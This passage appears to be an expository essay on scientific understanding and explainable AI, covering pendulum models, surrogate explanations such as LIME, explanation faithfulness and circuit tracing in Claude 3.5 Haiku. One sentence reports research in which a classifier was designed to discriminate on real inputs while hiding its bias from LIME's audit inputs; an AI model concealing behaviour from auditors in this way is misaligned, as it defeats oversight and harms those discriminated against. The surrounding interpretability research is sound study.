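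Wilkenfeld challenges de Regt with the case of Ptolemy's followers, who, he says, at first predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus did. If understanding depends only on successful use, they understood the planets better than someone who correctly put the sun in the center. De Regt and Gijsbers accept this conclusion. Wilkenfeld prefers to say that Ptolemy's followers could do more with their model, while the Copernicans had a more accurate one. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* sides with de Regt, arguing that truth contributes to understanding only by making a representation more usable.

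I think philosophers should require people's answers to what-if questions to be true, rather than every assumption in their models. Clara's idealizations then do no harm as long as she knows where they stop working. Ptolemy's followers also understood something, because they could say correctly where Mars would be next month. But they would have been wrong about how Venus looks through a telescope. A defender of pure usability can count this error against them only if someone at the time was interested in the question. We would still need to weigh different questions against each other, and a navigator in 1543 had good reason to care more about predictions than about the appearance of Venus.

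### Consulting an oracle

Some people can get true answers without any apparent understanding. Suppose Eva has a sealed box that gives the correct period for any pendulum, anywhere, released at any angle. Her answers for the 60-degree swing are better than Clara's. If understanding were the ability to produce correct answers, Eva would understand pendulums better than Clara.

The ability accounts can avoid this result because they require more than correct answers. Eva can't explain an answer in her own words or apply her reasoning to a playground swing. Without the box, she can't say whether a wide swing will take more or less time. She resembles Kelp's omniscient being, except that the knowledge is in the box.

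But Eva could use the box differently. She could ask for the periods of pendulums 1, 4 and 9 meters long and notice that they are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. She could change the weight and find that the period stays the same, then widen the swing and find that the period grows. After an afternoon of this, she would know roughly what Ben knows, and also that his formula is wrong for wide swings. By changing one thing at a time and seeing what followed, she would have used the box as a model and gained understanding, which merely asking it for an answer doesn't give her.

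It may seem unfair to credit Clara with an estimate she made on paper but not Eva with the answers in the box. If Clara and her paper together count as understanding, perhaps Eva and her box do too. The same question comes up in John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle concludes that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and some of his critics reply that the man and the book together do.

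Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, accepts that a combination such as a physics student with pen and paper can count as a single agent, but sets restrictions. The procedures that connect the agent's model to the world must be settled in advance, run as part of normal operation and be within the system's own capabilities. Otherwise, someone could credit a system with understanding by interpreting its outputs after the fact. A stronger version also requires the parts to work together as one reliable whole.

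On this view, Eva and her box together might well understand pendulums, but that doesn't mean that Eva does on her own. The difference matters in practice when a tool gives a wrong answer. If Clara types 98.1 instead of 9.81 into a calculator, she will get a period of 0.63 seconds for a one-meter pendulum. She will notice the mistake, because she knows that a pendulum of that length takes about two seconds. If a fault in the box produces the same number, Eva will probably write it down. Clara relies on her tools for precision, but she understands enough without them to catch a large mistake.

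### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn wanted an account of understanding that could apply to machines as well as people, so he avoided any requirement of consciousness, language or a feeling of insight. He treats understanding as a relation between an agent and some property of a target system, such as the period of a pendulum. On his account, an agent understands the property to the extent that

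1. the agent contains a model that is adequate for its purpose, in Parker's sense;
2. the model systematically tracks the property without merely memorizing it;
3. stable "bridge principles" connect the parts of the model to the target, as when Ben reads $g$ as gravity;
4. the agent can use the model to derive approximately correct conclusions about the property.

Understanding increases as models explain more with less. In Freeborn's historical example, Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars had been and could estimate its position between observations, much as Ana does with her pendulums. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss explained the inverse square by supposing that a source's influence spreads evenly in all directions. At a distance $r$, the influence then covers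 a sphere of area $4\pi r^2$, so its strength at any point falls with the square of $r$.

To distinguish a model from a memorized list, Freeborn uses a compression test. Let $D$ be the data, $H$ a hypothesis about them and $L$ the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write something down. The hypothesis compresses the data if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D),$$

where $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of bits needed for whatever the hypothesis leaves out.

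Suppose that each period in Ana's table takes 10 bits and Ben's formula takes 100. His formula won't match every measurement exactly, so he also needs about 2 bits per measurement to record the small errors. For Ana's four measurements, the table takes 40 bits and the formula with its corrections takes 108, so the formula doesn't compress them. For 1,000 measurements, the table takes 10,000 bits and the formula with its corrections takes 2,100. The formula is shorter from the thirteenth measurement onward, because each new measurement adds 10 bits to the table but only about 2 bits of corrections to the formula.

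A rule can be short and still describe the wrong pattern. If all the long pendulums in Ana's laboratory happen to be red, "red pendulums are slow" compresses her data fairly well. Freeborn adds a test of stability, in which someone changes features that should be irrelevant and checks whether the predictions stay about the same. If Ana paints a short pendulum red, a person using the color rule will get its period wrong, while Ben's answer won't change.

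These tests work only in combination with the other conditions. Someone who says "two seconds" about every pendulum has a very short rule and passes the stability test perfectly, so the predictions also have to be accurate. The tester must also already know which features are irrelevant. Freeborn accepts that relevance depends on which property people are interested in and on how they connect the model to the target. For example, a pendulum's color is irrelevant to its period but relevant to how easily someone can see the pendulum in the dark.

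His account also sets a deliberately low bar for understanding. It doesn't require a model to represent causes correctly, though he mentions a stricter causal version as a possible extension. A forecaster with a good barometer table could therefore count as having some understanding of storms, even if she believed she could prevent them by holding the needle still. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would attribute much less understanding to her, because she would get that what-if question wrong.

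### Fractured understanding

Freeborn applies his account to deep learning systems. These are neural networks, programs with many adjustable values that a training procedure sets by reducing the program's errors on examples. Many of these networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Ana makes a small version of such a function when she joins her four measurements with straight lines. A network that learned her lines and extended the last one would also give 8.65 seconds for the nine-meter pendulum.

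Networks may also do more than memorize. Freeborn trained one to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 plus 5 gives 2. He trained it on 60 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gave the right answers for those pairs but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose sharply to almost 100 percent. Its internal scores for the possible answers had also become organized around the sum of the two numbers, as expected if it was applying a general rule. Freeborn interprets this as a change from memorizing to understanding.

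A second experiment used Brahe's observations of Mars. One network fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky. It reproduced the observations and could fill in the gaps between them, but it contained no orbit. Freeborn built the other system around ellipses and let it learn only their size, shape and timing. It found the correct period, 687 days, and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit is from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. He grants that much of the credit may belong to the person who built in the ellipses, since choosing them was Kepler's great step.

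He develops the *fractured understanding hypothesis* from these and other cases. On this hypothesis, deep learning systems often have real understanding, but it tends to consist of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. The quantities a network uses internally also tend not to match the ones scientists would choose. Such a system can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks almost the same to a person, because it uses different pieces for the two problems.

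Freeborn plausibly explains why this would happen. A large network can fit its training data in very many ways, most of them patchy. Training improves the network in small steps, so it is likely to reach a patchy solution first. Once the errors are small, there is little pressure to replace that solution with a more unified one. There was such pressure on the network that learned to add, because its training also penalized large internal values, which favored simpler solutions.

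Freeborn's own experiments give stronger support to the claim that networks can understand than to the claim that their understanding is usually fractured. The addition network learned a general rule, and so did another network that learned the overall shape of a ring from individual points. The evidence of fracture comes mostly from other research. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that the language models they studied did arithmetic with a collection of partial rules of thumb. Freeborn also says that deep learning systems don't have to be fractured, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute with a single example. To test it properly, researchers would have to look inside many networks and count how often they find general rules.

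People can have fractured understanding too. Freeborn points out that a physicist catches a ball by relying on habits, not by solving Newton's equations. These habits work for the speeds and angles the physicist is used to. She would probably miss the ball on the Moon, though she could work out afterward on paper where it should have landed.

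## Simple models that stand in for opaque machine-learning systems

Eva learned about pendulums by changing one input to her sealed box at a time and recording the output. Engineers can use a similar method on a machine-learning system whose workings they can't follow. They run it on many inputs and fit a simpler model, called a *surrogate model*, to its outputs. The surrogate's target system is therefore another model, which has its own target in the world, such as an illness. A surrogate can represent the original model well and still represent the illness poorly.

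### Opaque with every number in view

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, lists three reasons why people may not understand a machine-learning system. Its owner may keep it secret, or people may lack the technical knowledge. Third, even the developers can read every number in a trained network and still not know why it gives the answers it does.

A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose someone has trained it on payslips to predict a worker's pay. Its inputs are the hours worked, $x_1$, in tens, and the hourly wage, $x_2$, in tens of pounds. It has two internal units, which add or subtract the inputs and square the result. (Most real networks use other functions, but squaring keeps the arithmetic short.) The output, in hundreds of pounds, combines the two units:

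$$u = (x_1+x_2)^2, \qquad v = (x_1-x_2)^2, \qquad \text{pay} = \tfrac{1}{4}u - \tfrac{1}{4}v.$$

For 20 hours at £30 an hour, $u$ is 25, $v$ is 1 and the output is 6, or £600. A reader can see all six weights (1, 1, 1, −1, ¼ and −¼), but none of them represents multiplication. The reader has to work through the algebra to find that the output is always $x_1x_2$.

The algebra is easy with six weights, but Fleisher notes that some networks have hundreds of billions of connections and that training sets their weights, so nobody has a plan showing what each one is for. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that a single weight can raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network. They describe one unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Sullivan, in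 *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, quotes Joel Dudley, who helped build a medical network called Deep Patient, as saying "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

### Fitting a simpler model to the network

To make a surrogate, an engineer chooses a set of inputs, runs the network on each of them, and trains a simple model to reproduce the outputs, including any that are wrong. A *global* surrogate covers every kind of input the network can receive, while a *local* one covers only inputs close to a particular case. Both leave the inside of the network alone, unlike methods that build more readable replacements for some of its parts.

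The classic local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced as a way to explain any classifier. For a network $f$ and an input $x$, LIME searches a family $G$ of simple models for the model $g$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, is the error that $g$ makes in reproducing the network's outputs near $x$, and $\pi_x$ gives the closest inputs the most weight. The second term, $\Omega$, penalizes the complexity of $g$ and might grow with the number of input features that $g$ uses. LIME generates inputs near $x$ by making small changes to $x$, such as removing words from a text or graying out patches of an image.

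Suppose a worker with 20 hours at £30 wants to know how the payroll network arrived at £600. If the engineer samples evenly around $(2, 3)$, the best-fitting flat surface is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 6.$$

According to this surrogate, ten more hours would add £300, and ten more pounds an hour would add £200. It answers some what-if questions much better than others:

| | Network | Surrogate |
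|---|---|---|
| 21 hours at £31 | 6.51 | 6.5 |
| 40 hours at £30 | 12 | 12 |
| 40 hours at £50 | 20 | 16 |
| 40 hours unpaid | 0 | 6 |

The gap between the network and the surrogate is $(x_1-2)(x_2-3)$. The surrogate therefore matches the network whenever only the hours or only the wage changes, however large the change. It goes wrong when both change a lot. For example, it predicts pay of £600 for a volunteer. It also misleads anyone who applies it to a different worker. For someone who earns £50 an hour, ten more hours add £500 to the network's output, not the £300 that the surrogate predicts.

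The complexity penalty can make the surrogate even more misleading. Suppose the engineer tests the four combinations made by raising or lowering the hours by one and the wage by £1, and the penalty is 0.05 for each input.

| Inputs used | Average squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and wage | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.1001 |
| Hours only | 0.0401 | 0.05 | 0.0901 |
| Wage only | 0.0901 | 0.05 | 0.1401 |
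| Neither | 0.1301 | 0 | 0.1301 |

Using the hours alone gives the lowest total, so LIME would return $3x_1$. A worker who saw this explanation might conclude that the network ignores wages.

The choice of samples matters too, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) names sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. For the same worker and the same network, ten more hours add £350 in the best-fitting surrogate if the engineer tries only 20 or 30 hours at £30 or £40, but £250 if she tries only 10 or 20 hours at £20 or £30.

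Even so, a rough local surrogate can expose a bad classifier to its developers without giving them exact coefficients. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a system of 500 decision trees that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 92.4 percent accuracy. Removing words one at a time with LIME showed that the system relied on a quirk of that collection of posts that would not help it classify other documents. In another well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

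### Surrogates as idealizations

Fleisher argues that surrogates like these can give people real understanding of a network, just as idealized models give scientists understanding of gases or animals. For example, biologists use a model that assumes vampire bats reproduce asexually and have an infinite population to explain why the bats share blood with hungry neighbors. Both assumptions are false, but nobody treats that as a reason to reject the explanation.

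He finds three benefits of idealization in LIME. First, its linear formula is simple enough for a person to follow. Second, setting the influence of some inputs to zero indicates that they are unimportant, much as the ideal gas law indicates that the forces between molecules are negligible. Third, considering only small changes keeps the focus on the patterns people care about. For example, a rejected loan applicant would rather know the effect of a modest rise in income than how the system treats people in very different circumstances.

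The comparison works best for simplicity and focus. It is more doubtful for flagging, because physicists know why they can neglect the forces between molecules and roughly when they no longer can. A person who sees that LIME has left out the wage can't tell whether the network doesn't use it or the penalty removed it from the surrogate. She can find out by changing the wage and running the network again, but then she learns whether the wage matters from that test rather than from the surrogate's zero.

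Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also defends simple surrogates but denies that they are either Galilean or Aristotelian idealizations, the two usual kinds. Removing a Galilean idealization gives a physicist a better model of the physical system, whereas putting all the missing detail back into a surrogate would only give an engineer the network she was trying to explain. An Aristotelian idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference, but engineers can often build many equally accurate surrogates that use different factors, and Páez sees no ground truth that would pick out one of them.

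His point about Galilean idealization is convincing. The other argument goes too far, because a network's response to a change in one input is a ground truth that anyone with access to the network can check. If two surrogates fit equally well, one using income and the other using postcode, an engineer can change the income, keep the postcode fixed, and see whether the network's output changes.

Páez concludes that surrogates are epistemic tools in Knuuttila's and Currie's sense, valuable because they help particular people use and reason about a system. His main example is a system that used patients' prescriptions, diagnoses and demographic details to classify their risk of type 2 diabetes as high or low. Bastani and colleagues extracted a single decision tree from it, which predicted less well than the original but was far easier to read. A developer could use the tree to look for faults,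 and an auditor could check it for unlawful criteria. Páez requires a surrogate to approximate the system reasonably well and to pass tests with actual users. He sides with philosophers who think understanding doesn't have to rest on truths, so he doesn't think the tree's inaccuracy disqualifies it.

He also thinks people can't understand a network through local methods alone, because these methods yield scattered correlations with no general rule behind them. The payroll example supports this, since someone who has only the surface fitted at 20 hours and £30 can't tell that an extra hour is worth more to a better-paid worker. But a small global tree would get many workers' pay wrong, so someone asking about her own case may still be better off with LIME.

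### Unfaithful explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, people should build models they can understand instead of using surrogates. She says that explaining an opaque model after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

Part of the objection is that a surrogate never matches the network completely. If it did, it could replace the network. High average agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. If a bank's network approves 95 of every 100 loan applications, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 95 percent of the time but gets every refusal wrong, and refusals are the decisions people are most likely to want explained.

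A surrogate can also give the same answer as the network for a different reason. Suppose the network refuses people by postcode, and a surrogate reproduces its refusals using income, because incomes are low in those postcodes. An applicant who gets a better-paid job and applies again from the same address will still be refused, although the surrogate suggested that a higher income would help. Fleisher quotes Babic and colleagues, who call such explanations "fool's gold" and the resulting understanding "ersatz".

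Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the network and are imperfectly faithful to it. He argues that they can still give significant understanding, because the bat model does so despite having both faults. This is a reply to the claim that surrogates could never give such understanding. It leaves open whether existing surrogates do, and Fleisher admits that different methods often disagree about which inputs mattered to the same decision.

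Other evidence counts more strongly against these explanation methods. Páez cites Kindermans and colleagues, who added a constant to all of a network's input data. The network performed just as well, but several explanation methods then attributed its outputs to the wrong inputs. Slack and colleagues showed that a classifier's bias can be hidden from LIME by designing the classifier to discriminate against real people but not on LIME's artificial inputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) reports a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that some widely used methods for scoring inputs can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Oh adds that methods designed for a specific question can do much better.

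Engineers have an advantage here over economists and ecologists. Knuuttila pointed out that nobody can compare a model directly with the hidden workings of an economy, but an engineer can run a network on any input she likes and compare its output with the surrogate's. She can't try every input, though, because even 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations. According to proofs that Oh cites, finding explanations that are both readable and faithful is computationally intractable for most networks of interest.

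Rudin's alternative is strongest where a readable model predicts about as well as an opaque one. Jung and colleagues studied 165,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A checklist of two factors, the defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court, did as well as an opaque system that used 64. Jung and colleagues fitted the checklist to the court cases, not to the opaque system's outputs, so it is a substitute for that system, although Páez lists it among his toy surrogates. It is therefore better evidence for Rudin's view than for Páez's. No one has found an equally short checklist for translation or image recognition, where many developers think deep networks have a large advantage. For those tasks, a surrogate tested on cases close to the one being explained is still better than no explanation.

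### Whether explanations help anyone predict a system

If understanding a system means being able to answer what-if questions about it, researchers can test an explanation by checking whether it helps people predict what the system will do. They have not often done so. Páez cites a 2021 survey of 117 papers that evaluated explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher". Only 36 included a study with users. In Bastani and colleagues' study, people identified more of the high-risk groups correctly with the decision tree than with a list of rules. Both were simplified models, so the comparison doesn't show how much either improved on having no explanation.

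Researchers distinguish two ways of predicting a system's output. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the system's answer to one question and an explanation of that answer, then predicts its answer to a changed version of the question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a language model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A person would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the person about the model, even though the original answer was right.

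Most of this recent work concerns explanations that language models write about their own answers. Readers use these explanations for the same purpose as LIME's, although only LIME's are fitted to the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares written lists of the inputs that mattered most with the model's own account of its reasoning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that, in comparisons of this sort, the reasoning was substantially more helpful for predicting the model's answers to changed inputs. It also reports that, in the 2025 research, explanations were more useful for tasks that depend on skill than for those that depend on knowledge.

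*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The study examined unusual behavior and mistakes by two language models, one about fifty times the size of the other. Five other language models, ranging from a fairly small one to the powerful Opus 4.8, acted as readers. Each predicted how the model under study would respond to altered prompts, once from the transcript alone and once with the model's explanation added. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either model. The researchers then trained the two models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones worse at predicting, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

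Language models are imperfect substitutes for human readers because they can predict a system's answers without using its explanations, a problem noted in the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. If a system answers 90 of 100 factual questions correctly, a reader that knows all the answers can predict those 90 replies without reading any explanations. A human who doesn't know the answers might learn more from the explanations, or might be more easily misled by them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests both people and language models. Its two phases let researchers separate what an explanation adds from what the reader could have guessed without it.

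These tests also measure only prediction, and correcting a system requires more than predicting what it will do. A developer who has noticed the snow behind the wolves knows which photographs to add to the training set. The 2016 experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues did include improving an untrustworthy classifier, and more tests of that kind would better show whether explanations are useful in practice.

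### From the network to the world

Páez suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to change how they live, since lower cholesterol and less tobacco move a person toward the low-risk group. But the tree is a model of the classifier, and the classifier works from medical records. A smoker whose doctor never recorded the habit might get a lower-risk classification without being any healthier. Páez grants that the tree does not supply the causal knowledge a patient needs, and calls it a first step toward that knowledge.

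A network is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the network. Scientists who explain a reliable network often want to conclude something about how the phenomenon itself works. In June 2026, Oh and Jin argued in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this conclusion doesn't follow even from perfect reliability and faithfulness, so better surrogates or networks alone will not close the gap.

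The payroll network, for example, predicts every payslip correctly, but it does so partly by adding the hours to the wage and squaring the sum. A perfectly faithful description of the network would include this step, which payroll clerks don't use. Another network might multiply the hours by the wage directly and make identical predictions, so checking the predictions against payslips can't reveal which network calculates pay as the payroll office does.

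Oh and Jin's main real-world example is a set of networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations of the networks highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the explanations were faithful to the networks in highlighting the markers. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

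Testing on images from new hospitals will not expose every such feature. Whether patients lay or stood for the X-ray may also have tracked the diagnosis in both of the study's image collections. To find out whether a network detects the disease or the posture, someone would need an X-ray of a sick patient in the posture typical of healthy ones, and would have to know enough about the disease to think of looking for one.

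Surrogates can still help people learn about the networks themselves. A developer who learns that her network relies on the markers has learned what she needed to know. Oh and Jin also accept that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world, if other theory or evidence makes them worth pursuing. This is compatible with Oh's earlier defense of such methods, which required scientists to test the results independently.

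### Link uncertainty

Sullivan asked what lets scientists learn about the world from a network they don't understand. She calls the obstacle *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target. Schelling's checkerboard model, for example, gave a possible explanation of segregation, but it could explain actual segregation only once researchers had evidence that people's preferences about neighbors affect where they move. Researchers didn't need to know how a particular computer ran the model to use it as an explanation.

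She separates link uncertainty from opacity by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer. The network can therefore help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least in patients like those it was trained on, who were mostly white.

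Deep Patient, the network Dudley worked on, is an intermediate case. Its developers trained it on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 conditions. It predicted schizophrenia surprisingly well but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected that the frequency of testing was a poor clue for diabetes, because doctors screen for it at routine checkups. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, which indicate disease only indirectly.

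The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it told them apart 91 percent of the time for men and 83 percent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones, and other evidence counted against the theory. The link between the network and the origins of sexual orientation was so weak that even very accurate predictions explained nothing about those origins.

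Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misdescribed what scientists lack. Because networks learn from data, scientists often have good evidence that the patterns they find exist. But they don't know the causal mechanism behind a pattern, and Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty".

*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) describes a case that fits Jensen's term rather well. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate model. A more readable model, trained on the same data, contained the rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals put asthma patients straight into intensive care, which kept them alive. The researchers inferred that the network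 had probably learned the same pattern, and decided against using the network. They had plenty of evidence that asthma was connected with survival, but if they had misread the cause and sent asthma patients home, some would have died.

### Learning about students from a network

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a more systematic way to learn about the world from a network. They observe that each part of a traditional scientific model typically represents something, whereas a network represents its target only as a whole. Scientists should therefore draw inferences from the whole network rather than from its weights.

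Their running example is an imaginary researcher, Laura, who uses real data from Portuguese schools to study how students' mathematics grades relate to their Portuguese grades, both on a scale from 0 to 20. She first fits a straight line, which predicts 0.77 more points in mathematics for every extra point in Portuguese, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. The slope of the line, one of the model's parameters, is the answer to her question. She then trains a neural network on all the data about each student, including age and parents' education. The average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but she can't read the answer to her question from any weight in the network.

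Laura first states the question precisely. She wants the expected mathematics grade $Y$ for a given Portuguese grade $X_p$. Next she checks that a perfect network could answer it. A network trained to minimize squared error approximates $m(X)$, the expected mathematics grade given everything known about a student, and probability theory guarantees that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p].$$

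So she can average the network's predictions for the students with a certain Portuguese grade. If three students have a 14 in Portuguese and the network predicts mathematics grades of 11, 13 and 15 for them, her estimate is 13.

LIME uses different inputs. It may change a student's Portuguese grade and leave everything else alone, which can produce students who could hardly exist. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such inputs acceptable for auditing how a network would behave in odd conditions, but learning about actual students requires realistic inputs. Laura does add artificial copies of her data in which the Portuguese grade is up to three points higher or lower, because teachers' marks vary by about that much anyway.

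Finally, she estimates how far off her answer could be, since the network may differ from the best possible predictor and she has a limited number of students to average over. She can be confident about Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, where mathematics grades rise with them. Outside that range she has few students, and the true value could be far from her estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network. Her combined interval also depends on the assumption, which she can't test, that the training procedure would find the best predictor on average.

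Laura hardly needs a network for this question, because she could average the students' actual mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend the method for cases where the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future, so that the network can predict the missing outcomes. They also restrict it to associations. If Laura wants to know whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise students' mathematics grades, she will have to run an experiment or make causal assumptions that she can't get from the network.

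## Models of the internal mechanisms of neural networks

Laura never needed to know what happened inside her network. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to describe, in terms people can follow, the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Like LIME, many of their methods build a simpler model of the network, but this model has to copy the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

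### Features instead of neurons

When a network processes an input, each of its internal units (neurons) produces a number, its *activation*. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so their activations are hard to interpret. One likely reason neurons respond this way is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons.

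Two units can hold three concepts, for example, if each concept has its own direction:

$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The first unit responds to all three concepts, so no single label fits it. If only A is present, the units read 1 and 0. A concept's score is the sum of each reading multiplied by the matching number in the concept's direction. A scores 1, while B and C both score −½, so ignoring negative scores leaves only the right concept. If all three concepts are present at once, their directions cancel and both units read zero. The arrangement works only when few concepts are present at a time.

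Researchers call this kind of readable building block a *feature*, although Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues admit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the notion is still fuzzy. A *circuit* is a group of features or neurons, together with the connections through which they produce some behavior.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that searches for features automatically. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. According to Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, training minimizes

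$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list, $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of features in use, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using more of them. People, or other language models, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

### Building a replacement model

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published a method for following a computation from feature to feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and its test on a small 18-layer research network. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024.

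Both networks read text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. Each layer typically has two main parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position.

The researchers first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, but a transcoder has to predict what an MLP will put out from what goes in, so it imitates a step of the computation. If $x^{\ell}$ is the information that reaches layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

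$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The matrices $W$ contain learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Because of the sum, a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

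Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. This model still makes mistakes, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt they study. They measure the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention pattern to the one the original network produced on that prompt. They call the result the *local replacement model*.

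From this they draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. An arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has weight 0.5. It then contributes 2. If everything else contributes 1, the Texas feature receives 3, and halving the strength of the Dallas feature should reduce this to 2.

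A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Removing the least influential nodes usually makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the behavior it explains by about 20 percent. The researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might first infer that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

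The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku output the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku's answer was no longer a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should have made no difference. Similar swaps needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not an American state.

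### How closely the replacement follows the original

Ameisen and colleagues ran the unadjusted replacement model for the 18-layer network on a varied set of texts. To exclude easy tokens, they counted only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. On these, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50 percent of the time. That is far better than chance, since there are thousands of possible tokens, but too low for the replacement to substitute for the original.

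The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, because error nodes correct any difference between the two. The match is therefore no evidence that they work in the same way. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node adds the missing 3, even if the transcoder arrived at 7 through a mechanism the MLP doesn't use.

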